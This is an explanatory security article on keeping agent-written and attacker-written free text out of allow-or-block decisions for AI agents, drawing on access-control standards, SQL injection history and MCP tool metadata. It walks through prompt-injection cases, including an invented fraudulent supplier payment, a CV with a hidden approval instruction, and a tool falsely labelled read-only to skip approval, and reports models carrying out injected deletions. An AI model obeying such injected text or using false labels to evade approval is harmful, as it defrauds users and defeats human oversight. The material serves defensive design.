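# Keeping Free-Text Context Out of Allow-or-Block Decisions for AI Agents

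## How an agent's action is allowed or blocked

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools. A tool is a function that other software carries out, such as sending an email, paying a supplier or running a command. A tool call is one proposed use of a tool, consisting of the tool's name and a value for each of its arguments. The model itself only produces text, and ordinary software around it runs the proposed call, so the call can still be blocked before it takes effect. The decision point is the component that returns allow or block, and the policy is the set of rules it applies.

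A decision point can consult plain data, such as an amount, an account number, or the identity of the person logged in. It can also consult free-text fields, which hold prose such as the reason an agent gives for a payment, a tool's description, or a summary of an email thread. A free-text field can contain any string, and its meaning depends on how a reader interprets it. The agent or an attacker may have written the text, and if an allow-or-block decision relies on it, whoever wrote it can influence what the agent is allowed to do. The obvious remedy is to keep free text out of the decision, but much of the difficulty is noticing all the ways it gets in.

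### Why the decision sits outside the model

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as sampling each action from a probability distribution that depends on the user's request, the record of earlier actions and their results, and any memory that persists between sessions. An email that the agent opened two steps ago is therefore part of the same input as the user's instruction. Models do not reliably treat the instruction as an order and the email as data, so AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor.

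The model can affect the outside world only through the orchestrator, the software that turns its output into actual calls, so AWS, Amazon's cloud business, places the control there. A rule in the model's own instructions fails when injected text overrides it. A check inside each tool's code is sturdier, but a company with many tools then has security logic in many places, which is hard to audit. The AWS product therefore puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocks every call unless a policy permits it. Administrators write the policies in Cedar, a small language without loops that always gives the same answer to the same request.

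Access-control standards split this job between a decision point, which only decides whether to allow a call, and an enforcement point, which intercepts the call, requests the decision and carries it out. This works only if every call is intercepted. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a system for screening agents' tool calls, explicitly requires that the software running the agent be able to catch each call and present it as a typed record before anything executes.

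### The four parts of a request

In attribute-based access control, rules test attributes, which are named facts with values, such as department = Cardiology. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), known as SP 800-162, is the reference text on the method, issued by the US standards institute NIST. The system grants or denies a request by comparing a policy with the attributes of the subject (who is asking), the attributes of the object (what the request touches), the operation, and the conditions of the environment. One of the guide's examples is a hospital rule that lets all nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. Because the rule doesn't name individuals, a nurse who joins next month gets access as soon as an administrator assigns the right attributes, whereas a list of permitted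 people would need a new entry. The advantage is larger for agents, because nobody can list in advance every call a model will make.

The AuthZEN working group of the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, has turned the same model into a message format. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a request as a subject, a resource (AuthZEN's word for the object), an action and an optional context. The subject and resource each have a type and an identifier; a subject might have the type "user" and an email address as its identifier. The action has a name, and the context describes the environment of the request. The decision point replies with true or false, and may attach a context of its own, such as a reason to display to the user. The Foundation approved the API as a final specification in January 2026.

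The standard specifies very little about what the context must contain. Gazitt and colleagues give examples (the time of day, the location the request came from, and the capabilities of the enforcement point) but allow other information too. They prescribe no keys or value types. A sender may include a link to a JSON Schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields that the receiver can use to check the request, but does not have to. Subject, action and resource each have an optional "properties" object that is just as open. The decision point also cannot tell whether a value is correct. Under the specification, it must trust the enforcement point, since that component will carry out the decision.

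Hu and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which environment conditions are detectable characteristics that are independent of subject and object, such as the current time or the threat level. A sentence that an agent writes to support its own request doesn't meet this definition, because it depends on the requester and no sensor detects it. The AuthZEN specification still allows such a sentence in a request's context.

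Drafts for agents already put agent-written values in the context. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) covers the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a format through which agents find and call tools, and maps MCP tool calls onto the request's four parts. In its example, an agent looks up a customer, and the context contains the agent's identity, which comes from a signed access token, and a case number, which comes from an argument the agent filled in. Both are strings in the finished request, and nothing marks the identity as verified. Software could check a case number's format, but the example declares it only as a string, so a paragraph of prose would pass. The working group has since moved to newer drafts, which *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) announced in July, and the worked example there has the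 same two values in its context.

An organisation that adopts the standard can narrow what the context contains. Logius' *Dutch government profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API* names particular context properties, including the time, a trace context for following a request across systems, and verifiable claims. Whether the context stays open therefore depends on each deployment, and it often stays open by default.

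### Prompt injection and the attacker

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model pursue its author's aims instead of the user's. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), attackers use it to trigger unauthorised tool calls, extract private data, skew the agent's reasoning or answers, or exhaust its resources. Some writers call it direct injection when the attacker is the user typing the prompt, and indirect injection when the attacker wrote an email, web page or file that the agent later opens.

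The indirect case matters most for free text in decisions, and it sets the threat model. The attacker writes some of the content the agent reads but cannot change the user's request, the code or the policy. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for agents designed under nearly the same assumptions. Instructions planted in documents, messages or tool results can influence which operations the agent proposes, their arguments and their order, but the agent cannot alter the policy or issue approvals. *Agenra*'s monitor must stop a forbidden call even when the agent proposes it deliberately. This requirement is sensible because a decision point cannot tell whether a call comes from a sound plan or a hijacked one.

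Siu and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, one who can also use malicious user prompts and poisoned memory. Excluding those attacks leaves one input that is certainly legitimate, the user's request, and everything else can be judged against it. An agent can also go wrong without an attacker, and *AgentTrust* lists over-eager planning, invented file paths and ambiguous instructions as causes. Attackers are harder to handle because they can adapt the text to the rules.

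A trustworthy tool can still return text written by an attacker, as when a mailbox tool correctly fetches a fraudulent message. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues contrast such retrieval with a designated directory field, which the application relies on for an authoritative address. The designation only moves the trust to the directory. If someone corrupts the directory, the message will go to the wrong place even though the monitor applies its rule correctly.

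### The Norwood payment

Consider an invented case. A user tells an agent, "Pay Norwood's October invoice." Norwood is a supplier, and the user's company has a bank account on file for it. An email in the inbox, which an attacker wrote, gives a different bank account. The agent reads the email and proposes this call:

`pay(payee_account, amount 1,200, currency EUR, invoice_id 4471, justification)`

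The payee account comes from the email. The agent writes "bank details updated, approved by finance" as its justification, but nobody in finance has approved anything.

The user's sentence contains a supplier's name and a month. It has no account number, no amount and no invoice number, so the agent had to find all of these in what it read. In the four-part form the request could look like this:

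| Part | Content | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the user | signed access token |
| Action | pay, with amount 1,200 and currency EUR | the agent's arguments |
| Resource | invoice 4471 | the agent's arguments |
| Context | identity of the agent | signed access token |
| Context | payee_account | the agent's arguments |
| Context | justification | the agent's arguments |

The payee account is in the context, as the destination account is in Tulshibagwale and Olivier's example of a funds transfer. The same open object therefore contains both the account that will receive the money and the sentence justifying the payment.

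*CapLite* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that run on small models, sorts the arguments of any tool that changes something. An argument carries authority unless the tool's schema marks it as free text, a date or time, a boolean, or a choice from a list. In the Norwood call, the payee account, amount and invoice number therefore carry authority, while the justification is payload. The currency is a choice from a list if the schema enumerates the codes. *CapLite* leaves payload text unconstrained, which would be harmless in the Norwood call provided that the decision to pay does not depend on the justification.

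### When a field decides

A tester can check that condition by changing only that field and seeing whether the outcome changes. If a payment goes through with the justification "bank details updated, approved by finance" but not with an empty one, the justification determines the outcome.

Let x be the free text, z everything else that bears on the decision, and f(x, z) the outcome, allow or block. The text does not affect the outcome if f(x, z) = f(x′, z) for every pair of texts x and x′ and every z. If two texts give different outcomes for even one z, the text does affect the decision. Security researchers call the first property noninterference, and *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, defines it this way for deterministic programs.

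*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave the original definition for people sharing a computer system. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Formally, for every possible sequence of commands, deleting the first group's commands must leave the output to each member of the second group unchanged. The best-known use has been military secrecy, where the first group handles classified material and the second must learn nothing of it. For an allow-or-block decision, the concern is influence rather than leakage. The first group is whoever writes the text, and the output is the ruling.

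Because the 1982 definition covers whole sequences, text that a system logs must also stay out of later decisions. The enforcement point can store the justification for an October payment of 1,200 euros in full, even if it contains lies, without letting it influence that payment. An accountant can then read it in December to see why the money left the company. But if a model reads the October log in November to work out which payee accounts are familiar, the justification helps decide November's payment, even though it passed the test on the October call alone.

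Under this definition, a function can read a field without depending on it. One of the Purdue examples is a function that returns y + y if x is positive and 2 × y otherwise. It inspects x, but its result is the same whatever x is. A Cedar rule that permits a payment whenever the justification contains "approved by finance" is deterministic, since it always gives the same answer to the same request, but its answer still depends on the text.

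An error is also an outcome, so if an overlong justification makes the request fail, the text has changed the result. In Gazitt and colleagues' design, a failed evaluation defaults to a denial, so an attacker who can only cause errors can block payments but can't get one approved. Blocked payments are a much smaller problem than fraudulent ones, though blocked actions might still be serious for a hospital or a power company.

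Testing can prove that a text field affects the decision, since one pair of texts with different outcomes is enough, but it cannot prove that the field has no effect, however many trials give the same outcome. According to Purdue University, a monitor cannot enforce noninterference by watching one run of a program, because the property compares what the program does across different inputs. Noninterference has to be established from the program's structure. The easiest way to prove that a field has no effect is to withhold it from the decision point, which cannot depend on the justification if it never receives it or anything computed from it.

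A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the natural requirement is that the probability of "allow" be the same whatever the text contains. Requiring only that both answers remain possible is too weak. The Purdue slides describe a system that outputs a secret letter 99.9% of the time and a random letter otherwise. It leaks nearly everything, but it satisfies a definition that considers only which outputs are possible, because any letter could still appear. A model judge that approves 99% of payments after one sentence and 1% after another would also satisfy that definition.

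The test does not show whether a field should affect the decision. The payee account should, because a policy that ignored it would be useless. The attacker's email influences the Norwood call through both the justification and the account number, but the test varies the justification while holding the account fixed, so by design it measures only the justification's influence. A company could remove the justification from every request and still pay the attacker if its policy allows any account to receive 1,200 euros.

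### Five routes from text to decision

Free text affects whether an agent's action is allowed or blocked when a rule matches words in it, a model judge reads it, a model derives the policy from it, a person approves the action because of it, or something infers an attribute from it.

Word matching is the crudest method. If a policy allows payment to a new account only when the justification mentions finance approval, an attacker only needs to get the agent to write those words. Rules that block actions based on words also work poorly. Siu and colleagues give the example of "delete file". A filter that blocks the phrase prevents legitimate clean-up, and one that allows it lets data be destroyed. The phrase is the same in both cases and does not show who asked for the deletion or why.

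Unlike word matching, a model judge can handle paraphrase. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) proposes a detector in which a root model has worker models examine an input segment by segment, then labels the whole input malicious or safe. The label determines whether the agent receives the input. Although the label has only two values, free text still determines which one the detector assigns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that such filters make attacks harder, since an attacker must deceive the detector as well as the agent, but they argue that the filters remain heuristic and cannot guarantee prevention.

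Text can also affect a decision before the agent makes any call, by shaping the rules. AWS lets an administrator describe in ordinary language which tools an agent may use and under what conditions, and a model translates the description into Cedar. Software then checks the result against the available tools and their parameters, and looks for logical faults, such as a policy that permits nobody because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. These checks are useful, but they would not catch a consistent rule that names the wrong account. In the AWS arrangement, an administrator writes the text, and the threat model treats administrators as honest. The approach becomes dangerous if a system writes a new policy for each task and lets the model read the inbox while doing so, because an attacker who cannot edit the policy can then influence it through text in the inbox.

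Free text can also influence the decision through a human reviewer. A busy manager who sees the Norwood call with its justification may well click "approve", and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded verifiers can let unsafe actions through. The monitor of Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues verifies that an approval exists for exactly this call and that nobody has used it before, but it cannot verify that the reviewer judged correctly.

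Free text's influence on a decision is hardest to see when a model uses the text to infer an attribute. Suppose that a model reads the justification and sets a field, bank_change_verified, to true, and that a fixed rule permits payment to a new account when the field is true. The policy doesn't mention free text, and the decision point receives a boolean. A file name or a tool's description can also lead to a false attribute. Some inference is unavoidable if a policy is to consider purpose, because, as Siu and colleagues note, the objectives behind an agent's behaviour are not explicitly available and a system must infer them. Hu and colleagues account for doubtful attributes by attaching a confidence score that a policy may consider, based on the source's standing, the value's freshness and how often somebody validates it. But if the score comes from the same model reading the same sentence,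 an attacker who can manipulate the attribute can manipulate the score too. In the notation of the test, the decision is now f(g(x), z), where g is the model that turned the text x into a boolean. Anyone who varies only what the decision point receives will conclude that the decision depends on a boolean, so detecting the text's influence requires varying x itself.

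## What SQL injection teaches and where the comparison fails

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. Many websites store their data in a database and send it commands in SQL, a language for querying and changing tables. Those commands often include text that a visitor typed. In an SQL injection attack, the database runs some of that text as SQL instead of treating it as data. Developers found a reliable remedy, which raises the question of whether it would also protect agents. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C calls the comparison dangerous. The comparison fails for the language model, but much of it holds for the decision point.

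### One query built two ways

Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, published in 2006, use the example of an online shop that stores its customers' credit cards. One page lists a customer's cards of a chosen type. The program builds the query by joining fixed pieces of SQL to two inputs, a user name and a number for the card type. If John chooses type 2, the database receives this:

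`SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2`

The database returns the card number from every row that meets both conditions. Now suppose that somebody submits `2 OR 1=1` as the card type. The program joins it on in the same place:

`SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2 OR 1=1`

SQL applies AND before OR, so the condition means (uname='John' AND cardtype=2) OR 1=1. Because 1=1 is always true, every row matches, and the page lists every customer's card numbers. The programmer expected only a number, but the visitor's input also added a condition to the query.

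A parameterized query keeps the command and the inputs apart. The program gives the database a command with placeholders:

`SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname=? AND cardtype=?`

The database works out the structure of this command without the inputs, which the program supplies separately. If the second input is `2 OR 1=1`, the database can only compare it with the card type. Some databases will reject it because it isn't a number, and others will try to convert it to one, but none will treat it as a third condition.

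### Injection as a change of structure

Su and Wassermann define injection with a parse tree, a diagram that divides a command into its grammatical parts. The leaves of the tree, read from left to right, are the command's text. In John's query, one node covers exactly the input 2 and is labeled as a number. In the altered query, no node covers exactly `2 OR 1=1`. The 2 belongs to the comparison with cardtype, under the AND, while 1=1 is attached to the OR higher up, so any node that covers the whole input also covers text that the programmer wrote.

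Formally, let U be the set of grammatical categories that an input may fill, such as numbers and the text inside quotation marks. The program combines fixed strings with inputs i₁, …, iₙ to produce a query q, and may first pass each input iₖ through a filter fₖ. The query is an injection attack if two conditions hold:

1. q has a valid parse tree.
2. For at least one k, no node in that tree both has a label in U and has exactly fₖ(iₖ) as its leaves.

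The first condition excludes gibberish that the database would not run anyway. U depends on the application. Bugzilla, a bug tracker, lets people save search conditions, so its U has to include whole search conditions, which makes one that is always true a legitimate search.

The definition treats the programmer's own text as correct, so a query the programmer wrote that deletes a needed table by mistake isn't an attack. It also doesn't cover whether an input is true or whether the sender is entitled to the result. The sample page takes the user name from the visitor's request without checking who the visitor is, so anyone who enters Mary's name gets Mary's cards. The query for Mary's cards has the same parse tree as the query for John's.

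Parameters therefore guarantee less than noninterference, because the input can still affect the result, though not the structure of the command. For example, a query with a parameter returns different cards for type 1 and type 2, as it should.

### Remedies that failed

The hacker magazine *Phrack* published an early account of SQL injection, *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), on 25 December 1998. It showed that visitors to some websites could add their own commands to queries on Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5. A colleague of rain.forest.puppy had reported this to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem.

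One type of Microsoft web template already defended against injection by escaping quotation marks, which means doubling each one so that the database treats it as an ordinary character instead of the end of a string. But SQL writes numbers without quotation marks, so an attacker could inject code through a numeric field without using any. Programmers were still relying on escaping to protect numeric fields years later. Su and Wassermann built this mistake into their shop, where the program escapes quotation marks in both inputs but the card type, a numeric field, remains open to attack.

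Other developers tried to filter out dangerous words and characters. Such filters examine the input alone, and Su and Wassermann object that they cannot establish anything about the structure of the finished query. A site that bans the single quotation mark turns away a customer named O'Brian and still leaves its numeric fields exposed. CISA and the FBI, in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), call input cleaning brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass. (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.)

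A third mistake was to trust text because it came from the organisation's own database. In second-order injection, a program safely stores an attacker's input as a string, and other code later fetches the string and joins it into a new query. Su and Wassermann describe a user who saves a destructive query fragment under a harmless label, and a colleague who then selects the label and runs the fragment. Their defence marks every input, whatever its source. An agent's memory has the same weakness, because text that was harmless when the agent saved it can mislead a model that reads it later.

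### Remedies that worked

In the 1998 article, after some advice on quotation marks and digits, rain.forest.puppy recommended the best remedy, which was to keep raw SQL out of web applications and pass the visitor's input to stored procedures as parameters. The programmer then doesn't have to predict what an attacker might type. In 2004, MySQL, a widely used database, added prepared statements, which pass input as parameters in ordinary queries.

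Promptfoo, a company that tests AI applications, points out that parameters protect values but do not protect table names, column names or sort order in the same way. CodeWall's *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform* describes an attack that used this gap. The consulting firm's platform saved users' searches in a database and passed the values as parameters, but it inserted the field names, which the sender also controlled, directly into the SQL. CodeWall's attacking agent gained full read and write access to the production database within two hours. A program that needs a variable column name can take it from a fixed list, which is an example of a closed type.

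Taint tracking software marks text from outside as tainted, follows the mark as the program copies and joins strings, and raises an alarm if tainted text reaches a query. Its weak point is the rule for removing the mark. Su and Wassermann reviewed two such systems that treated text as clean once it had passed the programmer's own filter, so a bad filter defeated the tracking. The University of Washington lecture slides *Static Analysis and Web App Security* (2010) likewise note that checked input is not always safe. Some defences for agents use the same idea by labelling values.

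A programming language's type system can catch the error before the program runs. Suppose the database library accepts only SafeQuery objects, and the only functions that can create them take SQL fixed in the source code, with the inputs supplied separately. A programmer who joins a visitor's text to a query gets an ordinary string, and code that passes that string to the database won't compile. Safety then no longer depends on every programmer remembering the rule. Su and Wassermann mention several typed interfaces for building queries, but object that programmers have to learn a new interface and that an enormous number of existing programs use the old ones. CISA and the FBI nevertheless want manufacturers to provide libraries that make the secure method the default.

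Su and Wassermann built SQLCHECK to check queries from existing programs before they reach the database. The program puts a marker before and after every input, and SQLCHECK parses the finished query with a modified grammar, in which a pair of markers may enclose only one complete item from an allowed category. If the parse fails, SQLCHECK blocks the query. They tested it on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. In each language, it stopped all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, and a check took about 3 milliseconds. They had already proved that the algorithm matches their definition, so the test mainly showed that they had programmed it correctly. The test included no attacks designed specifically to defeat SQLCHECK. An attacker could have found the markers, which were random four-letter strings, by trying every combination, but Su and Wassermann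 describe a fix for this.

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, extends the idea to every kind of input by treating a program's valid inputs as a formal language with an explicit grammar. The program checks the entire input against the grammar before acting on any part of it, and rejects whatever doesn't fit. LangSec also recommends keeping the grammar simple, because no algorithm can determine, for every pair of context-free grammars (the kind that describes most programming languages), whether both accept the same inputs. This matters when one component checks a message and another acts on it, since a message they parse differently can pass the check and then do something the check was meant to block.

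An attack on WordPress, which runs many websites, depended on a similar mismatch. According to Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026), attackers combined two flaws that became public in July 2026. The first flaw allowed SQL injection because some WordPress code failed to escape an input properly or to prepare the query around it. The second was that WordPress, when handling a batch of requests, could validate a request and then send it to code meant for a different one, so the input skipped the cleaning it should have received. Wordfence's firewall blocked more than 11 million attempts, but the company saw no surge in compromised sites, partly because WordPress forced an automatic update. For agents, this implies that the enforcement point should run exactly the parsed call that the decision point approved, because it may run something else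 if it parses the original text again.

### How common the flaw remains

In March 2024, twenty years after MySQL added prepared statements, CISA and the FBI issued their alert because criminals had used SQL injection against a file-transfer product. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) reported that the security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people.

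SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. MITRE, a US non-profit, based the list on 39,080 vulnerability records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). In the summer of 2026, the public database GCVE contained nearly 29,000 records of SQL injection flaws.

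David C, by contrast, says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is rare in websites today, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications, likewise classes it as low in frequency and high in impact. It is also not among the top ten weaknesses in a separate MITRE (2025) analysis of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A flaw that is unlikely to be in any one application can still produce many records, because records accumulate across a huge number of products. The remedy works where developers use it, but they still haven't applied it in thousands of programs.

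Similar neglect affects other well-understood flaws. CISA found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have been on MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019 (reported by Zorz, 2026, in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). If every developer had to apply a remedy for agents by hand at every tool, it would probably spread just as slowly.

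### The NCSC's argument

David C is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency. The argument in the NCSC post runs as follows:

1. In a database, instructions are things the engine does, and data is what it stores or uses in a query.
2. Parameterized queries work because they enforce this difference. Whatever a parameter contains, the engine can never interpret it as an instruction.
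3. A language model has no such difference inside it. It receives a sequence of tokens, or pieces of text, and predicts the next one.
4. Current defences detect attacks, train models to give priority to instructions, or mark which text is data. They all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.
5. Developers may therefore never be able to fix prompt injection as they fixed SQL injection, and should reduce its likelihood and its impact instead.

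The post gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey. Filtering out known attack phrases would help little, because the candidate could reword the sentence in endless ways. David C adds that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the agency's concern that breaches from prompt injection could exceed those of the SQL injection era.

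The step from the third premise to the conclusion is weaker than it looks. A query built by joining strings also reaches the database as a single sequence of characters, and commands are kept separate from data only when developers use the placeholder interface that vendors added. Somebody could build a model with a separate channel for data, and next-token prediction does not in itself prevent the model from learning to treat that channel's contents only as data.

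A better reason for pessimism is that an agent can't treat outside text as inert, the way a database treats a parameter. The database only has to store the parameter or compare it with something, but an agent looking for an invoice amount in an email has to interpret the email, and what it finds is supposed to change what it does next. A separate channel would show the model which text came from outside, but it would not determine in advance how that text may influence the model. This supports David C's cautious conclusion that a complete fix may never come, but it doesn't establish his stronger claim that the risk can't be mitigated.

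### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers stop treating prompt injection as a form of code injection and think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts a term from computer security. The original confused deputy, which Norm Hardy described in 1988, was a compiler on a machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to the system directory where it kept usage statistics, and that directory also contained the billing records. Users could choose the file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

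The compiler was acting for both the operator, who had given it access to the directory, and the user, who had chosen the output file. It used the operator's permission to carry out the user's request because the file name didn't specify whose permission should apply. Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use that capability for the output and its own for the statistics. The user would have no capability for the billing file and so couldn't direct any output there.

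In the Norwood case, the deputy is the agent, which pays an account the attacker chose, using the company's permission. A narrow capability for this task would allow payment only to the account on file for Norwood. David C claims that programmers can correct a classical deputy such as the compiler, but that nobody can make a language model reliably separate the wishes of the different people whose text it reads. Hardy's remedy doesn't require the model to do this, though, because software outside the model can check the capability.

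The NCSC post also cites a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This would stop the fraudulent payment. Applied strictly, it would also stop the agent from paying any invoice after reading one emailed by a supplier, since suppliers have no right to spend the company's money. A less strict version would restrict only the values that came from the supplier, which requires a record of where each value came from.

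### Applying the lesson to the decision point

The NCSC's argument is about the model, but the decision point is ordinary software, so its designers can make its input grammar as strict as they like. For the Norwood call, the grammar could require a currency from a fixed list, an amount below a limit, a whole number for the invoice and an account number in a standard format, and reject any call with a missing or additional field. David C likewise favours deterministic safeguards on what the system can do over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. The lesson of SQL injection therefore still applies where the model's output becomes a request.

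The conventional software around a language model can itself be open to SQL injection. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to language models, checks each caller's API key (a secret string that identifies the caller) against a database. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) explains that a query used in this check included the key in its text instead of passing it as a parameter. Someone without a valid key could send a crafted one to read the gateway's database and perhaps change it, which could expose the credentials stored there. Attackers exploited the flaw, and CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May 2026, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026).

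A policy engine would have the same flaw if a program built its rules by joining strings. For example, if the program wrote a new Cedar rule for each payment and pasted the agent's account number into the rule's text, a suitably punctuated "account number" could add a condition or a whole new rule. The account number can't change the rule if an administrator writes the rule in advance and the number arrives as an attribute of the request.

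A grammar constrains the justification much less, because the only category that fits it is "string", and every sentence is a valid string, whether or not it is true. "Bank details updated, approved by finance" would occupy a single leaf of the parse tree, as Su and Wassermann require. If the decision point then passes the string to a model judge, the judge interprets the words inside that leaf, and parameters don't protect against that. This resembles second-order injection, with the model in place of the second query, because one component handles the text safely but the text then causes an error in another.

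Even with all the prose removed, values can still be false. The attacker's account number in the Norwood call is well formed. International account numbers contain check digits that catch typing errors, but the attacker's account is real, so its digits are correct. A wrongly set bank_change_verified is also a valid boolean. The online shop had the same weakness, since a visitor could obtain Mary's cards with a well-formed query.

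Web developers have not solved access control as thoroughly as they solved injection. In OWASP's 2025 ranking, injection fell from third to fifth, while broken access control, which covers failures to enforce what each user may do, remained first. The problem is more serious for agents that make payments, because an attacker can succeed with one well-formed payment to the wrong account, without changing the structure of anything. To catch that payment, the decision point has to compare the account with a record the attacker could not have written, such as the company's supplier file.

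## Injection through names, descriptions and other metadata

Checking the payee account against the supplier file protects the Norwood payment only while outsiders can't change the file. An agent may reach that file through several tools, and the software around the agent may decide which tools need approval by reading a label supplied by each tool's author. Such a label is metadata, meaning text or a value that identifies or describes something else, as titles, file names and tool descriptions do.

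Whether text counts as metadata depends on how it is used. "Budget review" is content in the body of an email, but it is metadata when a calendar uses it as the name of a meeting. Developers tend to trust text more when it is metadata, because it is short, it sits in a named field, and software generates some of it, such as file sizes and dates. Agent software also usually loads tool descriptions alongside the developer's own instructions, before the user types anything. A developer who marks email bodies as untrusted may therefore still give the agent subject lines without that marking. But a field's name doesn't identify the person who filled it in, who is often a stranger.

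### Who writes the metadata

| Metadata | Who can write it | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, descriptions and parameter names | the author of the tool | which tool the agent calls, and with what arguments |
| Issue and pull-request titles | on a public code repository, almost anyone with an account | agents that sort bug reports or review code |
| File and branch names | anyone who can send a file or propose a change | agents that list folders, and rules that match paths |
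| Calendar titles and descriptions | anyone who can send an invitation | assistants that read the user's schedule |
| Package and skill descriptions | the publisher | what an agent installs or loads |
| Agent cards | the operator of another agent | which agent receives a task |

A skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads when a task seems to match the skill's description. An agent card is a document in which an agent lists its name and abilities for other agents under the Agent-to-Agent protocol. In MCP, another protocol, a server is a program that offers tools, and the client is the application through which the agent uses them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that both protocols communicate abilities mainly in natural language. The model sees each MCP tool's name, description and input schema but not its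 code, so it has to choose tools based on what their author wrote.

Metadata can cause harm in two ways. It can steer the agent that reads it, as when text in a calendar entry leads an assistant to run a command. It can also give the decision point a false attribute, as when a tool that deletes files is labeled read-only. The false label can cause harm even if the agent's model cannot be fooled, because ordinary software reads the label and acts on it.

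### Labels that servers give their own tools

MCP lets a server attach annotations to a tool. Four of them are booleans:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool doesn't modify its environment.
- `destructiveHint`: its changes may destroy something instead of only adding to it.
- `idempotentHint`: repeating a call with the same arguments is safe.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside entities.

The defaults are cautious. If a server sets no annotations, the client should assume that the tool can write, may destroy things, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

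Reviewers questioned this design before it entered the protocol. Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) recount that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The documentation for the official TypeScript library, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

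The outcome then depends on which servers count as trusted. The Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge that most clients trust any server the user has installed. If a user installs a server to try it out, those clients accept its labels as fact.

A false label could defeat the check on the Norwood payment. The company might install an outside server with a tool called `refresh_supplier`, which is described as returning a supplier's current record. The tool does return the record, but it also overwrites the bank account in the supplier file with one the server's author chose. The author sets `readOnlyHint` to true and `destructiveHint` to false.

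Suppose that the client follows the rule that Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, found in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. It asks for approval unless a tool's labels are read-only and non-destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world. Write r for read-only, d for destructive and w for open-world. The client then skips approval when

¬d ∧ (r ∨ ¬w)

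With honest labels, d is true, and with no labels it is true by default, so in both cases the client asks for approval. With the attacker's labels, d is false and r is true, so the call runs without approval. The agent sensibly requests the supplier's record before paying the supplier. It then proposes a payment to the account in that record, the decision point finds the same account in the supplier file and allows the payment, and the money goes to the attacker. Nobody injected an instruction, and every value had the right type. Changing only the labels changes whether the first call needs approval, so that decision depends on something the attacker wrote.

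Other clients rely on the same label. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT in developer mode respects `readOnlyHint` and treats tools without it as write actions, which need confirmation by default. Yao and colleagues found that the code editor VS Code asks for confirmation before ordinary tool calls but not before calls to tools marked read-only.

Yao and colleagues traced the default behavior of 41 open-source applications and developer kits and found that 32 had no approval step. In 39 of the 41, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. They also ran an injection test on four developer kits, using a server whose only protection was an accurate destructive label. The models attempted the injected deletion 180 times and succeeded every time.

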